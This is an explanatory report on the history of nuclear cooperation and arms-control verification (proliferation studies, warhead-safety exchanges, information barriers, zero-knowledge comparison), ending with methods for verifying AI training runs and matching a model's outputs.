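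Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The agency's technical cooperation programme helps members with work ranging from cancer treatment to uranium processing. They found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Looking at this kind of help separately is more informative than counting all agreements, because a hospital's radiation source does little for a bomb-maker. Matthew Kroenig made a similar distinction in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He found that countries were more likely to acquire a bomb if they had received help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, but that ordinary civilian cooperation had no clear effect.

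By contrast, Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. He agrees that nuclear power adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also attracts foreign scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors often need imported fuel and parts.

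The studies measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. CIRUS was a research reactor, so the 1956 agreement counts as civilian cooperation in Fuhrmann's data but would not make India a country with nuclear power in Miller's. Dependence on imported enriched fuel under safeguards could restrain a country that owns a power station, while a research reactor that runs on local uranium could help its owner build a bomb.

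None of these studies can fully separate the effect of assistance from the reasons countries received it. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are interested in a bomb, and a quarter of those start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid. If 16 of the 20 obtain aid, along with 40 of the other 80, then 4 of the 56 aided countries (7 per cent) start a programme. Only 1 of the 44 unaided countries (2 per cent) does, so aid appears to triple the risk even though it has no effect.

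Careful suppliers can create the opposite illusion. Suppose they recognise most of the 20 interested countries and help only 5 of them, and that aid doubles an interested country's chance of starting a programme from 20 to 40 per cent. Then 2 of the 45 aided countries start one (4 per cent), compared with 3 of the 55 unaided countries (5 per cent). Aid looks harmless although it doubles the risk in interested countries. Statistical controls help only as far as they capture a government's private interest in weapons, which governments try hard to hide. The evidence that sensitive assistance is dangerous is fairly convincing, because there is also a clear technical reason to expect the danger. The evidence on ordinary civilian assistance doesn't support a confident estimate in either direction.

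### What made the risk tolerable

In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor very similar to India's CIRUS, again with a promise of no military use. By 1974 Taiwan had secretly built a small plant for separating plutonium. It gave up that plant and an order for a larger one from France after the United States threatened to withdraw military aid, according to the Canadian Coalition. American pressure also made South Korea abandon a French reprocessing plant. India, unlike Taiwan, did not rely on the United States for its defence.

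Dependence of this kind increases the share of the loss that a response can prevent. In the earlier inequality, that share limits the value of detection. The recipient can depend on the other state for something besides the supplied goods. The reactor gave Canada little leverage over Taiwan, but the United States had a great deal because Taiwan relied on it for security. Leverage also has to last. Taiwan resumed work that could lead to a bomb, and the United States had to intervene again in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected.

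A supplier with a large technological lead could more easily keep its customers dependent, as in INTELSAT's early years. The lead was most effective when the supplier sold a service and kept the means of providing it. Canada did the reverse with the CIRUS reactor by training the people who would later manage without Canadian help. No lead was permanent, so a supplier had to compare how long its lead would last with the useful life of what it sold.

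Diversion also had to be detectable. Inspectors can compare a plant's uranium with its records, but they have no similar check for a milling machine, which can cut a merchant ship's propeller one week and a submarine's the next. A pledge about purpose is weaker still if the supplier can learn what the recipient intended only after an explosion.

Finally, the supplier had to gain enough to justify what it might lose. INTELSAT gave the United States an international network that it largely controlled. Canada gained goodwill from CIRUS and hoped for reactor sales. But it financed much of the later Rajasthan station with its own loans, and its officials came to fear that customers would see the Canadian design as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit". An exporter of AI chips today may have a large lead, but it would have little control over the chips it has already sold, because they need no special fuel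 and can run for years without their maker's help.

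## Sharing sensitive information between rivals

A state can't take back knowledge it has shared with a rival. Governments have still shared knowledge about nuclear weapons with the states their weapons threatened, mainly because an accident or theft on the other side could have been disastrous for both.

### A lock and a speech

In December 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. Their alarm led to the *permissive action link*, or PAL, a lock that stops a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The lock sits deep enough in the weapon that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it. Later versions also disable the warhead after a few wrong guesses. A thief with ten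 guesses at a six-digit code would have one chance in 100,000 of getting it right.

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the locks on American nuclear warheads in a public speech in Michigan. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to copy them. Soviet engineers needed only the idea to design locks for their own warheads, so McNaughton could share it without revealing any American circuit or warhead design.

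In the early 1980s Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and his hosts asked for PAL technology. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, reports that US Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. This reason was weak, because the treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone and helping states without them to make them, but China already had them and a PAL is a lock rather than a weapon. Chinese scientists showed interest in warhead safety again in the 1990s, and the US government again declined to help.

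### Ideas and know-how

In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) asks why states with experience in nuclear safety share their methods with some rivals and not others. His cases include the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. He argues that much depends on how complex the method is. A state can explain a simple idea in a speech, but a complex method also requires *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. To pass it on, engineers have to work together, ask about each other's systems and correct each other's mistakes.

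Such contact requires trust on both sides. The sending state's engineers may reveal how their own weapons work. The receiving state has to worry that a rival's device contains a hidden off switch, as Pakistani officials reportedly did about American locks after 2001. By the 1990s the locks were more sophisticated, and American engineers designed them into the warhead instead of adding them afterwards. Helping China would therefore have meant discussing warhead designs, which McNaughton did not need to do in 1962.

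Other safety methods also differ in how much they reveal. A better fence reveals nothing about a warhead, but *one-point safety* depends on the warhead's design. It means that if the explosive around the core goes off accidentally at a single point, there is no significant nuclear explosion. Teaching it therefore comes close to teaching weapon design, which made it the riskiest safety help to give, even though it might have prevented the worst accidents. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, concluded with his colleagues in 1994 that Chinese warheads apparently lacked this protection.

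A rival explanation is that a government that helps an adversary risks political attack at home. If hostility alone determined sharing, less would have been shared with the Soviet Union in 1962 than with China in 1994, but the opposite happened. However, a speech carries much less political risk than years of joint work, so political risk and Ding's theory can both explain the difference.

Proliferation risk is harder to dismiss. A rival might use what it learns to improve its warheads, or spread its weapons among more units because it trusts the locks on them. China had more to learn than Russia because it had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. Washington also worried about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

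Hecker's account raises another problem for the theory. American and Chinese scientists had been visiting each other since the 1970s, and in October 1994 his hosts at China's main weapons laboratory were candid and eager to work together. Washington then limited the contacts, and the ties weakened. The scientists' lack of trust was therefore partly a result of the political decision it is supposed to explain. There are too few cases to separate the three influences. Ding's argument is most convincing about the form of sharing, because it explains how an idea can reach a rival when relations are too poor for joint work.

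### Warhead safety with Russia

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian weapons laboratories were short of money and had thousands of warheads to dismantle. Participants in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) recall that Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos in December 1992 suggested cooperating on dismantlement. The US government was slow to reply, so the American laboratories began with small unclassified projects. In July 1993 six Americans met about thirty Russians in Ekaterinburg, and by the end of September the two sides had 40 projects under way, worth about $500,000 in total. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, both sides saw the early workshops as a stopgap until their governments could agree on a framework for more sensitive exchanges.

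That framework, known as WSSX, was the U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994). It contained these limits:

- The topics were safe dismantlement, protection of warheads "through external means", and the review of published material about warhead design.
- A steering committee from both countries' energy and defence ministries approved the programme by consensus, so either government could block a proposal.
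- The two sides could exchange only unclassified information, and either could mark what it sent as sensitive.
- The receiving side had to limit the number of people who saw sensitive information, and needed the sender's consent to pass it to a third party.
- The receiving side could use the information only for the agreed purposes.

The phrase "external means" limited that part of the work to containers, vehicles and guards, and excluded the inside of the warhead. Both governments had an interest in the topic of published material, since neither wanted other countries to learn warhead design from open sources. But the agreement gave neither side a way to check how the other used the information it received, and left disputes to consultation. The receiving side also gave up any claim for damage the information might cause, so the sender did not have to guarantee that its advice was sound.

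A container's specifications can reveal details of the weapon part it holds. Early in the cooperation, American engineers designed accident-resistant containers for the plutonium cores of dismantled Russian warheads, and had to settle sensitive questions about the cores' size and heat. Weapons-grade plutonium gives off roughly 2.3 watts per kilogram, so a core that produces 10 watts contains about 4 kg. A host can avoid revealing the true figure by stating a generous upper limit, but the container will then be heavier.

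Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, said that the joint scientific work produced nothing that either side could apply directly to a warhead. It did deepen the understanding of basic physics, he said, and helped the Russian scientists who maintained the weapons. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) lists the ground rules for a wider set of laboratory exchanges that the two governments organised in 1996. Scientists were to discuss only unclassified topics, avoid direct applications to warheads and choose work that benefited both countries. Such rules can prevent weapons scientists from sharing warhead designs, but not from improving their general knowledge of physics.

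The exchange also supported early work on information barriers. The governments renewed the agreement once and let it lapse in 2005. Participants remember the exchange as a success, and the containers were a concrete result. But most of these accounts come from people who ran the programme, and nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

### Safeguards with China

The exchange with China was narrower. The US State Department authorised it in July 1994. Hecker hoped it would cover warhead safety and basic science, but the department at first limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the US government, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, checked that the laboratories' contacts fitted American policy.

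Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The topics included guarding and accounting for nuclear material, export controls and techniques for verifying agreements. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine separate devices and procedures into one system for protecting nuclear material. China could adapt this guidance, which disclosed nothing about warheads, to its own buildings. The United States would not help with warhead safety or do joint research in weapons-related physics. It had also refused to let Chinese visitors see the Nevada test site, although China had shown Americans its own test site at Lop Nur in 1990.

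The restrictions also limited what the exchange could achieve. Hu Side, the former head of China's weapons laboratory, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. Most of the rest worked on subjects the exchange did not cover.

Sensitive information also reached the United States. Agnew brought rock from the tunnels at Lop Nur back to Los Alamos, where scientists wanted to know how the ground at Lop Nur carried seismic waves. As with the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, this knowledge helps analysts estimate the size of a test. The hosts knew that three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 had links to intelligence work.

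China still chose what its guests learned. In October 1994, its scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. During the same visit, they set off a nuclear device at Lop Nur without telling him. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads and that a July 1996 test demonstrated a safer explosive. The scientists' explanation was therefore partly true, but the Americans could not have checked it at the time.

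Hecker believes that China most wanted to learn how American laboratories organised research and trained young scientists. Rules on classified information do not cover this knowledge. Teaching safety skills requires close contact, and the sending state can hardly provide that contact without also passing on this knowledge.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee extended its inquiry to spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China held detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead for submarine missiles. In a classified report finished in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information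 on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced it had fired one of the laboratory's scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They held him in solitary confinement, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The newspaper later admitted it had trusted its government sources too much. Hecker is critical of the case but thinks the single count understated how serious Lee's security violations were.

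The report's critics did not deny that China had spied. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons, and advised the government to weigh the benefits of scientific contacts as well as their risks. Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the report, and complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources.

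None of this shows that the exchange leaked a warhead design, and no one had to prove a leak for the exchange to end. The joint projects began two years after the informant came forward, so they can't have been the source of the W88 information. The dates do not rule out a leak through the earlier visits, and Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for much of that time, has an obvious interest in defending them.

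American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and China cut its ties with the laboratories. Hu told Hecker that the accusation of theft had also humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose own families seemed to believe it. A senior Chinese general said the exchange could resume only if Washington stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The George W. Bush administration was willing to say only that it had been legal.

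Cooperation on civilian nuclear security did resume. Before the 2008 Olympics, for example, the two countries improved protection at eleven Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. According to NTI, even this official work had stopped by 2026 because of the wider rivalry. That July, NTI helped hold unofficial talks between experts near Beijing. Political difficulty explains the end of the exchange much better than the complexity of its subject, since the approved topics were among the least sensitive available.

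### Data from missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its engines and movement to engineers on the ground. A rival can also use this *telemetry* to work out what the missile can do. SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification, and the two governments then argued about what counted as impeding it. START banned nearly all telemetry encryption and required each side to hand over recordings of the telemetry from its test flights, along with the information needed to interpret them.

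Telemetry helped to check how many warheads a missile could carry. Near the end of powered flight, a small rocket stage releases the warheads one at a time. If its engine pushes with a steady force F, its acceleration is

a = F/m

where m is the remaining mass. Suppose the stage and its warheads weigh 2,000 kg and the engine pushes with 4,000 newtons. The acceleration is then 2.0 metres per second squared. After the release of a 250 kg warhead it rises to about 2.3, and each further release produces another step. An analyst can count the steps and estimate the weight of what the missile dropped.

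The receiving state could partly check the accuracy of the recordings, because its own ships, aircraft and ground stations picked up some of the same broadcasts and its radars tracked some of the flight. Wherever the two records overlapped, a mismatch could reveal an alteration. But the recordings were most useful for the parts of the flight that the receiving state had missed, where it had less to compare them with.

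New START reduced this exchange to at most five launches a year for each side and let the testing state choose which ones to share. Verification did not depend on the data, because the treaty did not limit the weight a missile could carry and inspectors could count warheads directly. Moscow had wanted to share less because it was testing new missiles while the United States was not, and because it feared that the data would help American missile defences. The United States would have had great difficulty proving that its missile-defence engineers were not using the recordings.

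### Passing intelligence on

Governments that share intelligence usually forbid the recipient from passing it on without the sender's consent. The sender has no right to search the recipient's files, so it normally discovers a breach only when the information turns up somewhere unexpected. In May 2017, newspapers reported that President Trump had told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops. They later identified the source as Israel, which had not agreed to the disclosure.

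A sender can word each recipient's copy slightly differently, so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker. This works only if the sender sees the leaked copy, so it can't detect a private briefing or an analyst who uses the report for a forbidden purpose. An ally that depends on future reports still has reason to follow the sender's restrictions, but a rival that receives a single warning has much less to lose by breaking them.

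Rivals therefore tend to send each other warnings without the details that would identify a source. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. More detail might have made the warning more convincing, but it could also have exposed how the United States learned of the plot.

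### Truth, delivery and use

An agreement to share knowledge can raise separate questions about whether the information is true, whether it arrived, and whether the receiving state uses it only as agreed.

| What a state sends | Can the receiver check that it is true? | Can the sender check how the receiver uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-test data | Partly, with its own sensors | No |
| Design for a safe container | Yes, by testing one | Partly, if it may visit the store |
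| Method for guarding nuclear material | Yes, by trying it out | Only at sites it may visit |
| Warning of an attack | Seldom in time | Seldom |

Delivery is the easiest of these to check, especially if the agreement sets a timetable. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (govinfo, 1994) records that Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to have their defence ministers exchange information every three months on strategic weapons that each side had deactivated or eliminated. A missing report would be obvious within days, and the other side could withhold its own in response.

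A state that shares sensitive information has difficulty checking how it is used, because the use takes place in offices and laboratories that the state can't enter, and often leaves no trace. Visitors can sometimes confirm that the receiving state has used a method as intended, but not that nobody has used it for anything else. Sometimes even the intended use can't be confirmed. After the Chinese exchange ended, Hecker could not tell how far China's weapons sites had adopted the security practices that American specialists had taught at civilian ones.

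Senders therefore controlled their risk mainly by choosing what to send. In the earlier example, a sender that could recover none of the loss could accept at most a 0.08 chance of misuse. Suppose it sends general guidance instead of a design, which lowers the gain from 10 to 6, the certain loss from leakage from 2 to 1, and the possible loss from misuse from 100 to 10. It can then accept a chance of misuse as high as (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The sender gives up two fifths of the gain but can share with a much less trustworthy rival.

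The choice also affects how much the sharing helps. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the PAL case to suggest that discussing risk-management protocols or incident reports may be safer than technical cooperation. Under the equivalent nuclear policy, China got better methods for guarding its plutonium but no American help in making its warheads less likely to explode by accident.

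## Tests of methods that check compliance without exposing secrets

An information barrier, which shows the inspector only a yes or a no, lets a host control what information it reveals during an inspection. Warheads need this protection because each isotope of plutonium or uranium emits gamma rays at its own energies, so inspectors with a good detector can work out what a warhead contains. In 1989 American scientists held such a detector against a missile launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, and within minutes it picked up both plutonium and uranium from the warhead inside. Looking at a warhead directly exposes even more. In a 1967 American trial with real warheads, inspectors with closer access judged better but also saw more classified design information.

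### A box that neither side fully trusts

An information barrier has detectors, a computer that compares their readings with agreed limits, and a display, usually a row of red and green lights. Shielding and one-way connections keep all other information inside. The host has to trust that no secrets escape, for example through a stray radio signal or a hidden memory, and the inspector has to trust that the display is accurate and that the host can't, for instance, turn it green with a concealed switch. Sealing the device more tightly makes such a switch harder for the inspector to find.

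Random selection helps protect inspectors against rigged equipment. If the host supplies ten seemingly identical measuring boxes and has rigged one, the inspector can pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. The chance of using the rigged box is then only one in ten. But the inspector can never take home the box that measured a warhead, because its memory may hold secrets.

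Designers can also choose which kind of test the box runs. An *attribute* test checks whether an object has properties that any warhead of a certain kind should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A *template* test compares the object's radiation with a stored recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Template tests are harder to fool, but the recording is secret, and someone has to establish that the first warhead was real. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, built a device of each kind. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, dates the attribute device to 1999 and says Sandia meant it for START III, a treaty the United States and Russia never concluded.

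### Six lights at Los Alamos

In the 1990s the United States helped pay for a store at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 34 tonnes of plutonium. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, but Russia classified the mass and isotopic composition of its weapon parts. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the American answer, which a Russian delegation watched at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. The device tested six attributes:

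| Attribute | What the object needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Its characteristic gamma rays, at a strength that chance would almost never produce |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | Separated before 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | Metal, which weapons use, and not plutonium oxide |
| Symmetry | None of eight groups of neutron detectors more than 15 per cent from their average |

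The limits themselves revealed no secret information. The United States had already disclosed, for instance, that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least 500 grams.

The team first measured two unclassified objects in an open mode, which shows the full readings. One was a lopsided arrangement of plates with too much plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide, so neither should have passed every test. The team then closed the barrier and measured the core of a real nuclear weapon, and the lights showed that it had the declared properties. The Russians chose the oxide to be measured again behind the barrier, to see whether its result stayed the same. Finally, the Americans showed that the device shut itself down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, and let the Russians examine the equipment.

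The demonstration tested one weapon core and two comparison objects, too few to estimate an error rate. It showed that the device could measure a classified part without displaying secrets. It gave weaker evidence that the lights reported the results accurately, because the hosts had built the device and an afternoon's examination can't rule out a hidden function. An attribute test also passes any sufficiently heavy lump of old, symmetrical, weapons-grade plutonium, so a state with spare plutonium could present a lump and keep the warhead. Mayak opened without the system because the United States and Russia never agreed on what to measure there.

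### Britain and Norway build one together

If neither side trusts an instrument that the other has built, they can try to build one jointly. Britain and Norway started doing this in 2007. Since Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain may not help it acquire any, they had to design the instrument without discussing any warhead secrets. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a light, battery-powered device made from ordinary commercial electronics. It checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed limit. The team wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code much closer to what the processor executes, to find out which version a suspicious partner could check more easily.

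The first tests used substitute materials. In autumn 2012 the team measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in samples of hundreds of grams with various isotopic ratios. The results led to improvements, which the team tested in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. The team used the measurements to estimate how often the instrument would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. Both governments call the instrument a research tool and say that its results for unknown objects in the field are still hard to interpret.

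Even a small error rate matters when many warheads are tested. Suppose a device wrongly fails 2 per cent of genuine warheads. In a campaign to dismantle 100 warheads, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The parties would need to agree beforehand how many repeat measurements are enough to resolve a failed test. Otherwise, a host that complied fully would probably be falsely accused.

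The two countries also practised inspections, in Norway in 2008 and 2009 and at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. In the 2010 exercise, Norwegians inspected a fictional nuclear power called Torland, whose British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The inspectors received no building plans and could not learn how the warhead containers were made. They therefore could not judge whether a seal would hold, whether the host could deceive the radiation detector, or what routes material might take out of the building. The information barrier could not help, because the inspectors lacked ordinary knowledge of its surroundings. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might disclose some classified details about how a building is protected and then change its guarding arrangements to compensate.

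### Two role-played inspections

In 2017 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States simulated a joint inspection, LETTERPRESS, at Honington, an air base in eastern England where Britain once kept nuclear weapons (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program*, 2017). Benz, Allen and colleagues call it an "in-play success" for a multinational inspection team in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019). Success in a role-play shows that states with and without nuclear weapons can divide the work of inspection, but it doesn't measure how often such a team would detect cheating.

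France and Germany organised two nuclear disarmament verification exercises, called NuDiVe, at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. In the first, in September 2019, players from 11 countries acted as hosts, inspectors and evaluators, as Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues describe. The *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* reports that the second, in April 2022, added more advanced equipment. The inspectors had to confirm that a fictional state had dismantled a warhead without diverting its plutonium, but they were not allowed to watch the dismantlement. Instead, they had to show that the room was empty beforehand, follow every container in and out, and show that the room was empty afterwards.

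A small radioactive source stood in for the warhead and gave off about as much radiation as 50 grams of plutonium, less than a hundredth of the IAEA's 8 kg. The exit gates could detect that amount unless it was heavily shielded. A gamma-ray camera searched the walls for hidden compartments, and Sandia's template device checked that the object entering was the one the inspectors had seen before. Before photographs left the secure area, the hosts computed a *hash* of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector read the string aloud to colleagues outside, who could recompute it when the file arrived.

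The instruments mostly worked. The problems began after the dismantlement, when the hosts suggested sealing the plutonium container in another room and the inspectors there agreed without asking their leader. Nobody had searched that room or the cart used to move the container. For a time, only one inspector was watching several hosts. One of the room's two cameras froze. The terminal for the electronic seal then failed, and the hosts brought a replacement that nobody had authenticated. One host leaned over the open container. After reviewing the footage, the inspectors concluded that they could not rule out diversion.

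The hosts were confident that nothing could have gone missing. If they were right, a compliant state ended the week under suspicion. The evaluators blamed poor preparation, conflicting instructions and weak communication more than the technology, and noted that some of the players were new to the subject. Trained teams would make fewer mistakes, but a few minutes without reliable observation could still spoil days of good measurements.

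### Comparing objects without measuring them

All these systems collect secret data and then protect them. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed never collecting the data. They borrowed the idea from *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a simple version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

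The experiment sends a beam of neutrons through an object onto detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and some of the neutrons that enter it turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The number of bubbles shows how much of the beam got through the object, so a row of detectors records a rough image of the object's inside, which would be highly classified for a warhead.

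The host therefore gives each detector some bubbles in advance. Suppose an open beam would produce 1,191 bubbles, the total in the experiment, and that at one position a genuine object lets through enough neutrons to produce 500. The host preloads that detector with 691. Exposure behind a genuine object then brings the total to about 1,191. Every other detector reaches the same total, so the inspector sees only numbers that anyone could have predicted without the object. If a false object lets through enough neutrons to produce 600 bubbles, that detector ends at about 1,291, which differs visibly from the rest.

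The host could cheat by matching the preloads to a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object, and one of the objects is a reference that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps a warhead from a missile the inspector chose. Take ten objects, of which nine are fakes. The host's best plan is to prepare nine sets for the fakes and one for the reference. It escapes if the reference happens to receive its own set, which has a probability of 1/n with n objects. Otherwise at least one object and its set don't match, and the host escapes only if the measurement misses this, with a probability β. The total is at most

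chance of escape = 1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With n = 10 and β = 0.1, this is 0.19. A second round with fresh detectors and a fresh random choice would reduce it to about 0.04, if the two rounds are independent.

For the experiment, Philippe and colleagues arranged 5-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood. They used no nuclear material, seven detectors in a single row, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. They compared the totals N with the expected number using

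T = Σ (N − 1,191)² / (2 × 1,191 + N_ref)

where N_ref is the number of bubbles that the genuine object produces at that position. The denominator is the expected random scatter, so a genuine object scores about 7 on average, one for each detector.

| Object under the hood | Score T | Chance that a genuine object would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47 per cent |
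| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| One aluminium cube in place of steel | 17.9 | 1.3 per cent |

A rule that wrongly fails 5 per cent of genuine objects would have caught all four fakes. A rule that wrongly fails only 1 per cent has a limit of about 18.5 and would have passed the last fake. Counting more bubbles would better separate fakes from genuine objects. Each object's measurement was the sum of ten exposures of about four minutes, so longer measurements are practical.

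The result for the genuine object was consistent with chance, as it should be if the inspector learns nothing. This protection fails if the host presents a fake or makes an honest mistake with the preloads, because the numbers are then no longer flat and reveal something about the design. That discourages cheating, but even a careful host may fear revealing secrets by mistake. The random scatter can also leak information unless the host measures the reference object many times before setting the preloads.

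Steel and aluminium cubes differ greatly from a warhead, and Philippe and colleagues call for tests with nuclear materials and other neutron energies, which would show differences in composition as well as shape. One later design uses slow neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb at particular energies. The host places a secret filter in the beam, and the inspector sees only the combined effect of filter and object. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) used beam data from a five-minute measurement that recorded about 820,000 neutrons, but simulated the weapon core. Its secrecy argument assumes that the signal depends only on the combined thickness of the filter and object.

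No treaty has yet used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge comparison to confirm that an object is a warhead, but treaties have used simpler radiation measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors under the INF Treaty carried a neutron detector that could distinguish missile types. The neutron test under New START checked that an object was not nuclear.

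### Re-running pieces of a training run

An inspector can stand near a warhead, but a training run may have finished months before the inspection, leaving only a file of weights and whatever records the developer kept. Inspectors can check these records because training consists of many small calculations that anyone with the same inputs can repeat.

During the training run, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the inspector a hash of each saved copy and of the data used between copies. The hashes reveal nothing useful, but the developer can't change the files later without the inspector noticing. Afterwards the inspector picks some intervals at random. For each, a computer loads the saved weights, repeats the training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The odds of detection follow the same rule as for the IAEA's containers.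 If 1 per cent of 10,000 intervals is false, 229 checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one and require about 2.3 per cent of the original computation.

The comparison is the weak point because the inspector has to accept small mismatches. Chips round their results, so two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can get different totals, and these differences grow over many steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, introduced the method with a tolerance for such mismatches. The same year, other researchers used the tolerance to forge records that passed the check, with much less computation than real training needs.

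*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that relies on the fact that a model briefly performs better on data it has just seen. If a saved copy of the model shows no such improvement, the developer probably did not train on the data it declared. Combined with a fixed source of randomness, the test caught all the forgeries known at the time, on small language models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method that removes the need to allow for small differences when training is repeated. The developer computes at higher precision, rounds to lower precision, and records which way it rounded the close cases. A second party using a different type of Nvidia chip could then reproduce the training exactly. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million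 parameters (individual weights), whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

Re-running the training exposes the weights, the data and the training code to the computer that does it. That computer would have to be on the host's territory, watched by both sides, which brings back the problem of the box. A cryptographic proof would avoid this. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved that a developer had trained an image model correctly, without revealing the model or its data. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step, for a model of 10 million parameters and 16 images at a time. At that speed, producing a proof for a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

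None of these methods can show that the declared run was the only one. A developer could present a complete and accurate record of a permitted run while using other chips to train another model.

### Matching outputs to a model

An agreement might require a developer to use only the model that outsiders have tested. An inspector then has to check that this model produced a given answer. Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely ones. If the developer fixes the source of randomness in advance, the tested model should write nearly the same answer twice. A trusted computer runs the tested model on the same question and counts the tokens in the original answer that don't match.

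In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues tested a score for detecting a provider that secretly runs a cheaper version of its model, with each weight rounded to 4 bits. When they compared randomly chosen altered and honest samples of 300 tokens, roughly a page of text, the altered one got the more suspicious score more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This test requires nothing extra from the provider. If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough.

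*TOPLOC* (2025), by Jack Min Ong and colleagues, relies on such a record. The record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that writes a billion tokens a day would produce about 8 gigabytes of records daily. In tests on different types of chip, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

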